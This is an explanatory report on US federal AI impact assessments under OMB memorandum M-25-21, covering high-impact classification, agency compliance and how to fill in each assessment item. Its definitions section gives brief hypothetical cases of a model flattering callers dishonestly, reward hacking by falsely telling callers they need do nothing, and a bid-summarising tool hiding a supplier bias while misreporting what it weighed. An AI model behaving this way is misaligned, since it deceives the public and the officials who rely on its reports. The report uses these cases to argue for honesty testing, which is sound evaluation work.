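# Performance Metrics in US Federal AI Impact Assessments, and the Honesty Tests They Leave Out

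## What an AI impact assessment is and what honesty means in a model

An AI impact assessment is a document that a United States federal agency must complete before it puts a high-impact AI system into use. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency records the system's purpose, data, performance, likely effects and cost, and an official signs the assessment to accept the risk. The requirement comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for the rest of the executive branch. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the current rules on 3 April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum makes the assessment one of seven "minimum practices" for high-impact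 AI. The other six are testing before deployment, monitoring afterwards, training for operators, human oversight, appeals for affected people, and feedback from users and the public.

Most of an assessment concerns whether a system does its job. Many agencies now also use, or plan to use, language models, which produce explanations and advice as well as scores. An official may want to know whether such a model's statements match the information it is working from, and cannot tell that from a performance figure.

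### Who writes it and who signs it

M-25-21 requires agencies to write impact assessments but does not specify which office must write them. An agency could give the work to the programme office that wants the system, its technology staff, or the staff of its Chief AI Officer, the official every agency must appoint to promote AI and oversee its risks.

An agency must finish the assessment before deployment and update it periodically while the system is in use. Agencies had until April 2026, a year after the memorandum, to document that they followed the minimum practices for high-impact uses. They must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply.

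An assessment involves at least two people besides its author. A reviewer from inside the agency who did not help develop the system reads the assessment and identifies concerns or gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the person who signs to accept the risk. Vought wants the power to accept risk held at the lowest appropriate level and encourages agencies to give it to officials who answer for the programme's results. The signer may therefore be someone whose own programme needs the system, which makes the reviewer's comments especially important. M-25-21 does not require the reviewer to have technical qualifications or run any tests.

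### The rules since 2020

This policy starts with Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2020, in his first term. M-25-21 still requires agencies to keep their use of AI trustworthy, secure and accountable in accordance with the order. It also covers independent regulatory agencies, which the order did not.

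President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to OMB memorandum M-24-10, issued on 28 March 2024 by Shalanda Young, then OMB's director. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) required minimum practices for two classes of AI system, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting". Agencies also had to identify such systems in their use case inventories, the public lists of AI uses that they update every year.

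President Trump revoked the Biden order at the start of his second term. As Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains, the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under that order, so Executive Order 14179 later started a review of the inherited policies. M-25-21 resulted from that review and replaced M-24-10.

M-25-21 differs less from M-24-10, the memo it replaced, than the politics might suggest. Brookings calls the new guidance similar to the old, and FedScoop reported that some of the same structures survived. Both memos call for a Chief AI Officer within 60 days, a governance board under a deputy secretary at the larger agencies, and a yearly inventory. M-25-21 puts much more emphasis on rapid adoption, and it uses the single category "high-impact" where M-24-10 had two. The White House list of OMB memoranda through 24 June 2026 shows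 no successor to M-25-21.

### Why newer documents may refer to "SI"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which appears on the White House site as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute, places no obligation on private parties and contains no penalty.

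Agencies do not have to reissue older documents, as the National Law Review points out. M-25-21 can therefore keep its title and wording, but an assessment that an agency completes under it today may well have "SI" on the cover.

Federal agencies so far use both "AI" and "super intelligence". *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that requires the new term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles but exempts legal language and historical records. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that officials were mostly complying, though department websites still used both terms. The State Department's page on one supply-chain initiative calls it an effort on "Super Intelligence" and later uses "AI" four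 times. A search for an agency's assessments or inventory therefore needs to include both terms.

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a different statute, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Since the order does not change older documents, the memorandum's own definition should still determine what the memorandum covers. The order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence", which only Congress can enact.

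### Eight terms, with a benefits office as the example

A fictional benefits agency uses a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. For each claim, the model outputs a recommendation to approve or deny, a reason and a stated confidence level. Caseworkers and claimants can also ask it questions.

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. If experienced caseworkers decide 1,000 claims afresh and find the model's recommendation right in 900, its accuracy is 90%. Accuracy, error rates and time saved are task-performance metrics, which measure how well a system does its assigned job.

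*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Suppose the model reported 95% confidence in its recommendations on 200 of those 1,000 claims. If 190 of the 200 are right, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only 150 are right, caseworkers who trust the 95% figure will let through 50 mistakes where they expected 10. Accuracy across all 1,000 claims could be 90% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model is well calibrated.

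*Truthfulness* is whether what a model states is true. A model can be accurate but untruthful in the same case. For example, it might correctly recommend approval but cite a regulation that does not exist as its reason.

*Honesty* is whether what a model states matches what it internally represents as true, as far as tests can show. For example, a model that tells a claimant her payslip is missing is honest on that point if it also represents the payslip as missing internally. Before a language model produces a word, it turns the text it is given into long lists of numbers, which can carry information that the final answer leaves out or contradicts. A tester can try to read that information directly or, more simply, ask the model for the same fact in several neutral ways and see which answer it gives consistently. Both methods yield inferences that can be mistaken, so the definition is limited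 to what tests can show.

A model can be truthful without being honest. Suppose a claimant asks whether her form arrived by the 5 May deadline. The form is stamped 3 May, but the stamp is smudged and the model has misread the 3 as an 8. Whenever a caseworker asks when the form arrived, the model answers 8 May. The model has also been instructed to keep callers happy, and it tells the claimant that her form arrived on time. That answer happens to be true, but it is not honest, because it contradicts the date the model was working from.

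A model can also be honest and wrong. Suppose the income limit for the benefit rose from $2,000 to $2,400 a month in January, but the model's training data ends the previous autumn. The model tells a caller the old limit. It gives the same figure however the question is worded, and tests of its internal workings find no other. The answer is honest, but a caller with a monthly income of $2,200 may fail to claim money the agency owes her.

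An accuracy test would mark the answer about the deadline correct and the answer about the income limit wrong. But the outdated limit is easier to fix, because the agency can supply the new figure. The model would still tend to please callers, so when a form really is late and the model reads the stamp correctly, it could falsely reassure the caller.

*Propensity* is what a model tends to do when it has the choice, rather than what it can do. A capability test might show that the model can write a convincing denial letter based on an invented regulation. A propensity evaluation would measure how often it does so when a caseworker asks for a letter and no real regulation fits. The propensity result is usually more useful to the agency, since almost any capable language model can invent a regulation on request.

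A *shortcut* is a way of scoring well on a test without doing the task the test is meant to measure. Suppose the agency trains a fraud detector on old claims, and nearly all the proven frauds came from one field office that used an unusual scanner. The detector can score very well on other claims from the same set by picking up the scanner's marks, but it will be of little use once the office replaces the scanner.

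*Reward hacking* is a narrower term for when a model exploits a flaw in its training signal or grader to earn a high score without doing the intended task. For example, an agency might train a telephone assistant by rewarding it whenever a caller doesn't call back. The assistant can earn that reward by solving callers' problems or by falsely telling them they don't need to do anything more.

A *hidden objective* is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose. A "goal" here can be as little as a consistent tendency in the model's output. For example, a tool that summarises bids for a contracting officer might have learned in training to favour one supplier. It describes that supplier's bids slightly more favourably, but when the officer asks what it weighed, it lists only price and quality.

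Not all of these terms apply to every system. M-25-21 covers all kinds of machine learning, and Vought specifies that no system is too simple to count. A simple formula that ranks claims by fraud risk makes no statements, so there is little to test for honesty, but it can still be badly calibrated or rely on a shortcut.

### What M-25-21 asks, and the question it leaves

M-25-21 comes closest to addressing honesty in a list of factors that can create or worsen risk, where the first item is AI outputs that are "inaccurate or misleading". The list explains how risks arise but does not require any measurement. The words "honest", "truthful" and "calibration" do not appear in the memorandum, and none of the seven minimum practices requires a measure of honesty or calibration under another name. "Misleading" appears once more, in the definition of a significant modification, where it refers to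 documentation that a change to the system has made unreliable.

"Misleading" is a poor substitute for "dishonest" because it describes an output's effect on the reader. The outdated income limit misleads the caller even though the model is honest. In the deadline example, the model is dishonest, but its assurance leaves the claimant with a correct belief. An agency could therefore count its misleading outputs carefully and still have no measure of honesty.

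M-25-21 says a little more about shortcuts. Its procurement advice encourages agencies, where practicable, to check that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data. A footnote warns that such training can make a model look accurate in tests but perform worse in real use. This is sound advice about one kind of shortcut, but it is neither required nor part of the impact assessment.

All of this concerns only the text of M-25-21, which describes its practices as an initial baseline and encourages agencies to develop their own. An agency may therefore test for honesty and report the result. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025), a separate OMB memorandum on buying language models, mentions honesty once. It lists honesty among the benchmark scores an agency may request from a vendor, but does not define it.

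An assessment that satisfies every item in M-25-21 should contain evidence of how well the system does its job. But it may contain nothing on whether the model's stated confidence can be trusted, whether its statements match what it represents as true, whether it got its scores by doing the task, or whether an undisclosed goal affects its output. For each of these, it matters whether there is a test an agency could run and how far an official could rely on the result.

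## Deciding whether a system must be assessed

Before completing an impact assessment, an agency must decide whether the planned use of AI is high-impact. If it is not, M-25-21 requires neither the assessment nor the other six minimum practices. Agencies make this decision themselves for each use, so the same model can require an assessment in one office but not in another.

### The "principal basis" test

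A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
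- strategic assets, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information.

The effect is usually easy to establish, since denying a benefit clearly matters to the claimant. It is harder to establish that the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision, and Vought does not define the term. He says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot avoid the label just by having a person approve each result. But he adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a sensitive decision process without being high-impact, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision.

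If a caseworker at the fictional benefits agency opens the model's recommendation, reads the stated reason and clicks "deny", the recommendation is a principal basis for the denial, even though a human made the decision. If she instead reads the whole file and reaches her own view before checking the model's answer for anything she missed, the recommendation probably is not a principal basis. Many caseworkers will do something in between, and the same caseworker may be more thorough on a quiet morning than at the end of a long day.

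The Biden-era test was broader, covering AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). A recommendation can significantly influence a caseworker even when she has other good grounds for her decision. Vought acknowledges that AI can create risk even when it "merely informs" a decision, but he requires the minimum practices only for high-impact uses. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, criticises the new wording. She says it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the decision process at all.

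### Uses presumed to be high-impact

M-25-21 lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, traffic control, immigration risk assessments and federal hiring. The benefits category includes applications, eligibility decisions, fraud detection and penalties, so it covers both the claims model and the fraud detector described earlier. Translation is also listed if the response is legally binding or the exchange directly informs an agency decision.

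Vought limits the presumption to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for decisions in these areas, which weakens it. An agency with a listed use must therefore still decide whether its AI plays that role, just as an agency with an unlisted use must. The main difference is that the agency with the listed use must put a negative answer in writing.

### Determinations, pilots, waivers and exclusions

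An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must send a written determination to the agency's Chief AI Officer. The Chief AI Officer must give it to OMB on request and can reverse it at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of the determination and the justification for it, as far as law and policy allow.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. People who interact with the system should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. M-25-21 sets no limit on the number of users or months, so it could be hard to deny the exemption, based on the text alone, to a pilot that affects thousands of claimants for a year.

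A use with a waiver is still high-impact, but the agency may skip one or more of the minimum practices, which could include the impact assessment. To grant a waiver, the Chief AI Officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, and must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

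M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices, though Vought encourages them to comply. The Department of Defense has a narrower exemption. It must still apply the minimum practices to high-impact uses outside national security systems and its intelligence elements, but it does not have to list its individual uses in an inventory, so the public has much less information about whether it complies.

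### What agencies reported for 2025

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). In 2024, under the older test, the equivalent share was 16.5%.

The share varies enormously between agencies. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register built from OMB's data file, gives these counts:

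| Agency | All reported uses | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI uses are still in research. That explanation is less convincing for Health and Human Services, where Brookings counted 89 uses that support health and medical services.

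Agencies classified another 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that agencies gave "principal basis" as the reason for many of these, and she called the definition "extremely narrow". Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety, 175 remained high-impact and 32 did not. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies relied on the new "principal basis" wording in more than half of the 32 cases.

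The record on completed assessments is poor. AI Analytics counts 445 high-impact uses, of which 37, or about 8%, have a completed impact assessment, 91 have one in progress, and 317 have no answer. The 8% figure probably understates compliance, because agencies have to answer the question only for fully deployed uses and the tally doesn't separate those from the rest. The tally also seems to leave out an April 2026 update from Veterans Affairs, which says it has complied for 90 deployed uses. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some required information about risk measures. A missing entry does not prove that an agency skipped the work, but the public has no way to check.

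### The April 2026 deadline

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices.

Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and the independent review was incomplete.

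Other agencies reclassified systems from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted those systems from the minimum practices. The Department of Energy did this for two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, both general-purpose Microsoft products. The Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These changes may be correct, since an assistant that drafts emails is not usually a principal basis for a decision. But when an agency reclassifies a system just before a deadline, the written reason deserves a closer look.

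The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services did not reply to FedScoop or post updated inventories. In its earlier 2025 inventory, Justice reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

### OPM's reading of the test

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, published its own interpretation on 27 August 2026. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Scott Kupor (2026) concludes that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI-assisted work. His reason is that the official's own review justifies the decision.

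Résumé screening is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but Kupor would typically treat it as not high-impact if the AI extracts and summarises an applicant's documents and the official then reviews the whole package, not only the summary, and justifies the decision from the underlying record. If officials simply ratify the output, or copy the AI's reason for rejecting someone without checking it, the use is high-impact. Kupor would also likely count a score as a principal basis, even when a human certifies it, if an official cannot trace it to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers.

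Kupor developed these views in consultation with OMB, but they are not OMB determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if they conflict with it. OPM wants agencies to use more AI in hiring, and its post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* calls them "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard.

In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomes the clearer instructions but objects that a tool can have a significant effect on an outcome without being subject to the minimum practices. One of his examples is applicant evaluation, where an AI summary or recommendation will strongly influence who gets the job.

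Kupor's conditions partly address this objection, because an official who reviews the record carefully has independent grounds for the decision. But agencies often want summaries so that staff can read less. If a full application takes 20 minutes to read and officials now decide in four minutes, they are probably relying on the summary. Even an official who reads everything may look first for whatever the summary emphasised.

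M-25-21 also does not require an agency that classes the use as not high-impact to monitor whether the review still happens. Kupor does call for sampling and quality assurance, and under his model determination an agency commits to reconsider if an audit shows that the review is not working. An official signing such a determination should therefore ask for evidence of how staff use the output, such as how long they spend reading it and the reasons they record.

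### When an agency has no process

In an advisory made public on 28 September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) concluded that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports. The SBA's inventory also omitted a pilot of a model to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans.

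SBA managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent, and the inspector general disagreed. Fraud detection is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so the managers would at least need a written determination to support their view. The Chief AI Officer would have to certify a pilot exemption, and OMB requires agencies to include even exempt pilots in their inventories. The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

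In April, FedScoop listed the SBA among the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses. An agency may report none in its inventory because it has none or because it has not looked properly.

### Applying the test to America.gov

President Trump signed an order to create America.gov, a single website for federal information and services, on the same day he signed the "Super Intelligence" terminology order. People will be able to ask questions in plain language and, where agencies allow it, complete transactions. According to the National Law Review, the site will cover public-facing services that have more than 100,000 users a year and that people can access or apply for online. Exclusions include tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence community. OMB's implementation memorandum is due by late December 2026.

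Some likely functions of the site's AI are easy to classify. If it only gives an office's opening hours, it is not high-impact. If it decides whether someone may submit a benefits application, it falls in a category presumed to be high-impact, and its output is a principal basis for that decision.

Systems that give advice are harder to classify. The caller from the earlier example, who has a monthly income of $2,200 and is told the old $2,000 limit, might instead ask America.gov whether she qualifies, get the same wrong answer and never apply. An agency could argue that the AI was not a basis for any decision, because no official denied her claim. She would still lose access to the benefit, and she would have no denial to appeal. The order requires any AI on the site to be "accurate, reliable, and transparent", but that requirement does not settle whether advice like this needs an impact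 assessment. OMB could settle the question in the implementation memorandum.

### Assistants used across an office

General-purpose assistants are the hardest case because they have no single purpose. At the benefits agency, a press officer might use one to polish an announcement while a caseworker uses it to summarise medical evidence for a disability claim. The press officer's use is plainly not high-impact, but the caseworker's may well be if she bases her decision on the summary.

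The inventory rules make this difference easy to miss. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common uses, including drafting documents, summarising long reports, writing code and searching agency information, that an agency may report in one collective entry each, even if many offices do them. The agency must still report any high-impact use individually, but someone has to notice that use first. Veterans Affairs, for example, lists "Summarization of Clinical Data" as high-impact, but another office's summaries could be reported under the collective entry without anyone examining them.

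According to FedScoop, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said at an industry event that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act reported deploying a major chatbot in 2025.

An assistant can also come to be used for high-impact work without anyone deciding that it should. For example, an agency might approve it for drafting, and six months later caseworkers might be pasting claims into it. Under M-25-21, a significant change in purpose or context is a reason to reassess a system, but this assistant was never assessed. OMB's procurement rules for language models apply at every risk level, but following them does not show the agency how its caseworkers use the assistant.

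AI summaries can have a large combined effect even if no single summary is a principal basis for a decision. Suppose 500 employees each read ten summaries a day and 1% of the summaries omit an important fact. They would then read 50 misleading summaries every working day, yet the agency could classify every use correctly and not have to assess the assistant.

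## Filling in purpose, benefit, data and performance

Once an agency classifies an AI use as high-impact, its impact assessment must cover the seven items (A to G) in section 4(b)(ii) of M-25-21. The memo sets no length, format or passing score for any of them. OMB promises agencies templates for their AI strategies and compliance plans, but the memo mentions none specifically for impact assessments.

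### The claims example

The fictional benefits agency also wants a second, narrower tool. To qualify for its disability benefit, a claimant must submit certain medical evidence, such as a recent specialist's report. Files can run to hundreds of pages. A language model reads the file and classifies the required evidence as "present" or "missing", and a caseworker then checks the answer. If the caseworker accepts a "missing" answer, the agency returns the claim without deciding it. Because the tool can delay or block someone's benefit, the agency classes it as high-impact.

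The figures in this example are invented. The agency tests the model on 1,000 closed files, after senior examiners have settled the right answer for each. The model is right on 92% of them. Staff who do the same check without the model are right on 90% of files. Average handling time falls from 30 minutes to 12.

### Item A: purpose and expected benefit

The agency must state the AI's purpose and expected benefit, and must support this with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis". The "or" makes a number optional, so an agency can either report the minutes it saves or explain in prose why the tool should help. Vought mentions costs, customer experience and expected positive outcomes as things to assess, but does not prescribe an accuracy figure. The benefits agency could therefore complete item A without mentioning the 92%.

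Item A does require a comparison with existing agency processes. This is its most useful demand, because 92% would be a poor result if staff were right on 98% of files. An official at the benefits agency might write:

> The tool shows the caseworker whether a disability claim file contains the medical evidence that the agency's rules require. It does not judge the evidence or recommend a decision on the claim. In a test on 1,000 closed files, the tool was right on 920 (92%). Caseworkers doing the same check unaided are right on 90%. Average handling time fell from 30 minutes to 12. At 50,000 claims a year, the agency expects to save 15,000 staff hours and to tell claimants sooner if evidence is missing.

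This entry satisfies item A, but it does not establish that the tool is more accurate than staff. Another sample of 1,000 files would give a slightly different score, and the 95% margin of error around 92% is about plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. If the staff figure comes from a separate sample of 1,000 files, it has its own margin of error, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from half a point in the staff's favour to 4.5 points in the tool's.

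The agency can get a firmer answer by having staff and the model check the same files, then counting the files that only one of them gets right. If the model alone is right on 30 files and staff alone on 10, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. If the counts are 100 and 80, the gap is still 20 files, but chance could explain it fairly easily. Until the agency has those counts, the safer claim is that the tool is about as accurate as staff and much faster.

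The 92% also describes the model working alone. In the new process, a caseworker sees the model's answer and spends 12 minutes on the file. She may catch most of the model's mistakes, or accept its answers because she no longer has time to read everything. The agency has to test caseworkers and the model together to learn how accurate the office will be.

### Item B: data and model capability

Item B covers "the quality and appropriateness of the relevant data and model capability". The agency must summarise the data used to design, develop, train, test and operate the AI, and say whether the data suits the intended purpose. It must describe how it collected and prepared the data and say whether it will release the data publicly. Where applicable, it must describe information in the data about classes that federal nondiscrimination law protects, such as age or disability.

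M-25-21 does not define "model capability", and the supporting material that it lists for item B is all about data. A test score is the natural evidence of capability, but item B does not name one. For the claims tool, an official might write:

> The vendor trained the underlying model on text that the agency has not examined. The vendor's summary of that text is in Annex 2. The agency tested the tool on 1,000 files drawn at random from disability claims that closed last year. Senior examiners recorded whether each file contained the required evidence, without seeing the tool's answers. In operation, the tool will read complete files, including scanned and handwritten pages. The files contain claimants' ages and details of their disabilities. The agency will not release them as open data because they are medical records. The tool is capable of the task. It correctly reported whether the evidence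 was present for 920 of the 1,000 files tested.

A reviewer should ask how many of the 1,000 files contained the evidence. If 800 did, a tool that answered "present" every time would score 80% without reading anything, so 92% is a smaller achievement than it first appears. The reviewer should also ask whether last year's files resemble next year's. A new claim form or a switch to a different scanner could make the old result a poor guide. (M-25-21's separate advice on checking for training on test data also applies here.)

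The entry shows what the model can do, which is all item B requires, but not how it tends to behave. Suppose a specialist's report is in the file but the scan is too faint to read. The model might flag the page as unreadable, answer "missing", or describe an invented report. The official could complete the entry without knowing which of these the model usually does. Two models that were each right on 920 files could handle the faint page differently.

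### Items C, D and E: impacts, reassessment and costs

For item C, the agency documents how the AI could affect the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the potential impacts of using or not using it. The entry should refer to any relevant waivers and privacy impact assessments (the separate documents agencies write about systems that handle personal information). It must also describe how the agency plans to reduce any harm it expects.

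The most helpful evidence for item C is a breakdown of the errors. Suppose that in 60 of its 80 mistakes, the claims tool marked evidence as missing when it was in the file, and in the other 20 it marked evidence as present when it was not. The 60 claimants face a delay and a request for papers they have already sent. The other 20 claims go forward without the evidence, and the agency may deny them when a quick letter could have fixed the problem. If the two numbers were swapped, the accuracy would still be 92%, but the agency would be harming people differently and would need different safeguards.

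In his memo on hiring, Kupor recommends that agencies checking the accuracy of AI that screens documents pay particular attention to decisions that would remove an applicant from consideration. The same reasoning suggests that the benefits agency should check "missing" answers more often than "present" ones. But the agency should also consider that without the tool, claimants would wait longer and staff would get about 100 files wrong in every 1,000.

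Item D requires a schedule for reassessing the system and procedures for reassessing it after a significant modification. M-25-21 leaves the interval to the agency. A good entry would specify the dates, the test and who must run it. For example, the agency might test the claims tool on 500 fresh files every six months, and again whenever the vendor replaces the model or the agency changes its evidence rules. The agency may need a contract term requiring notice of model changes, since a vendor can update a hosted model without any action by the customer.

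Item E requires a summary of direct costs and expected savings, "if any". At $50 an hour, the 15,000 hours in the draft entry would be worth $750,000 a year. That becomes a cash saving only if the agency cuts overtime or leaves posts unfilled. Otherwise, staff can do other work, which is a benefit worth reporting but should not offset the licence fee in the accounts. Item E does not require an estimate of what mistakes will cost. At 50,000 claims a year, an 8% error rate would mean 4,000 wrong answers for caseworkers to catch, compared with about 5,000 mistakes by staff working unaided.

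### Items F and G: review and signature

Item F is the independent reviewer's comments, and item G is the signature of the official who accepts the risk. Vought does not require the agency to resolve the comments before the official signs. If the reviewer of the claims tool writes that nobody has tested the caseworkers and the model together, the official can still sign.

The signature identifies who is responsible but adds no evidence about the system. The agency could make the review more useful by giving the reviewer the 80 files the model got wrong as well as the summary score. A reviewer who reads them will often notice a pattern that can't be seen in the score, such as a cluster of handwritten reports.

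A Chief AI Officer can also waive the independent review. FedScoop found such a waiver at the Department of Energy, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. But the department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool did not need a waiver.

### Testing before deployment

The figures in items A and B usually come from pre-deployment testing, which section 4(b)(i) of M-25-21 requires as a separate minimum practice. The agency must identify the expected benefits and develop tests and risk mitigation plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes. The memo does not specify a sample size, a metric or a minimum score.

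An agency that buys access to a language model often cannot see the model's code, internal workings or training data, but it must still test the system. M-25-21 gives two examples: querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results.

To test the claims tool by querying it, the agency would first choose files and have examiners decide the right answer for each. It would then send each file to the service with the same instructions and settings that caseworkers will use, record the answer, date and model version, and compare the answers with the examiners'. It should send some files more than once, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

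Querying is usually the better choice, because the agency keeps the correct answers to itself and sees every output. If the vendor runs the test, the agency relies on the vendor to report all the results, and the vendor holds files that the agency may want to reuse in a later test. Both methods show only inputs and outputs, so the agency cannot look inside the model for information that its answer leaves out.

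Test results also apply only to the instructions the agency tested, which is a serious limitation for general-purpose chat tools because employees write their own. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two such tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA staff had shared 135 prompts on an internal application, 79 of them clinical. VA did not centrally select or evaluate these prompts or their output, even though a prompt's wording can greatly affect the result. If the benefits agency lets caseworkers rewrite the claims tool's instructions, its 92% test result will no longer apply to the tool they are using.

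### Privacy gaps in OMB's guidance

A realistic test of the claims tool requires real medical records or very close substitutes, which could be exposed if sent to an outside service. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that OMB had not given agencies enough help with this problem.

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO convened 12 experts, who identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy when using AI. GAO judged that OMB could address ten of these, and found that OMB's guidance fully addressed two (workforce skills and the ability to use privacy protections at scale) and partly addressed the other eight.

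Three of the gaps directly affect impact assessments. OMB requires agencies to test AI but does not explain how to avoid exposing sensitive data during testing. It requires them to document privacy impacts but provides no standard metrics for doing so. It also does not explain how a privacy impact assessment should address AI risks. The official who completes item C for the claims tool can therefore write a paragraph about privacy without measuring anything.

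In principle, the agency could measure disclosure by placing invented claimants' details in some test files and counting how often the tool reveals them in answers about other people's claims. A count of zero would be better evidence of safety than a general assurance, though it would not prove that the tool is safe. Using invented records would also make the test less risky, but it might make the results less realistic, and the experts on GAO's panel warned that removing sensitive data can reduce a model's performance.

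*GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that GAO wants OMB to specify the known privacy risks and to issue more guidance on evaluation, auditing and performance metrics. OMB did not comment on GAO's draft. Better privacy guidance would not supply the missing honesty tests. The panel listed deceptive outputs as a privacy risk, but its example was deepfakes, where the concern is how false content harms individuals. GAO did not assess whether OMB's guidance helps agencies test a model for honesty.

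Agencies also find testing difficult for reasons other than privacy. In a separate review of AI procurement, GAO interviewed officials at five agencies, including VA and the Department of Homeland Security, who identified early testing and continuous evaluation among their main challenges. AI systems vary widely and can be hard to assess, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

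### Monitoring after deployment

Section 4(b)(iii) of M-25-21 requires agencies to keep testing a high-impact system once it is in use, and to have people review it periodically, "where feasible". The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or the context of use. The memo lets agencies choose the method and frequency. It also requires a plan to stop using the AI when it is not performing "at an appropriate level", but does not define that level.

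The benefits agency might have an examiner recheck 200 random files every month without seeing the model's answers. The margin of error around a score of 92% would be almost four points either way, small enough to reveal a sudden drop to 80% but not a slide to 90%. Over a full year, the agency would recheck 2,400 files, which would cut the margin to about one point and make the slide detectable. The agency should therefore look at the running total as well as each month's score, and decide before deployment what result would make it stop using the model.

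Auditors and users have asked for this kind of follow-up. GAO officials told Military Times that organisations should monitor metrics such as accuracy and error rates, and set thresholds for correcting or retiring a system. Chris Macinkowicz of the Veterans of Foreign Wars wanted assurance that VA would check its AI a month, six months and a year after deployment.

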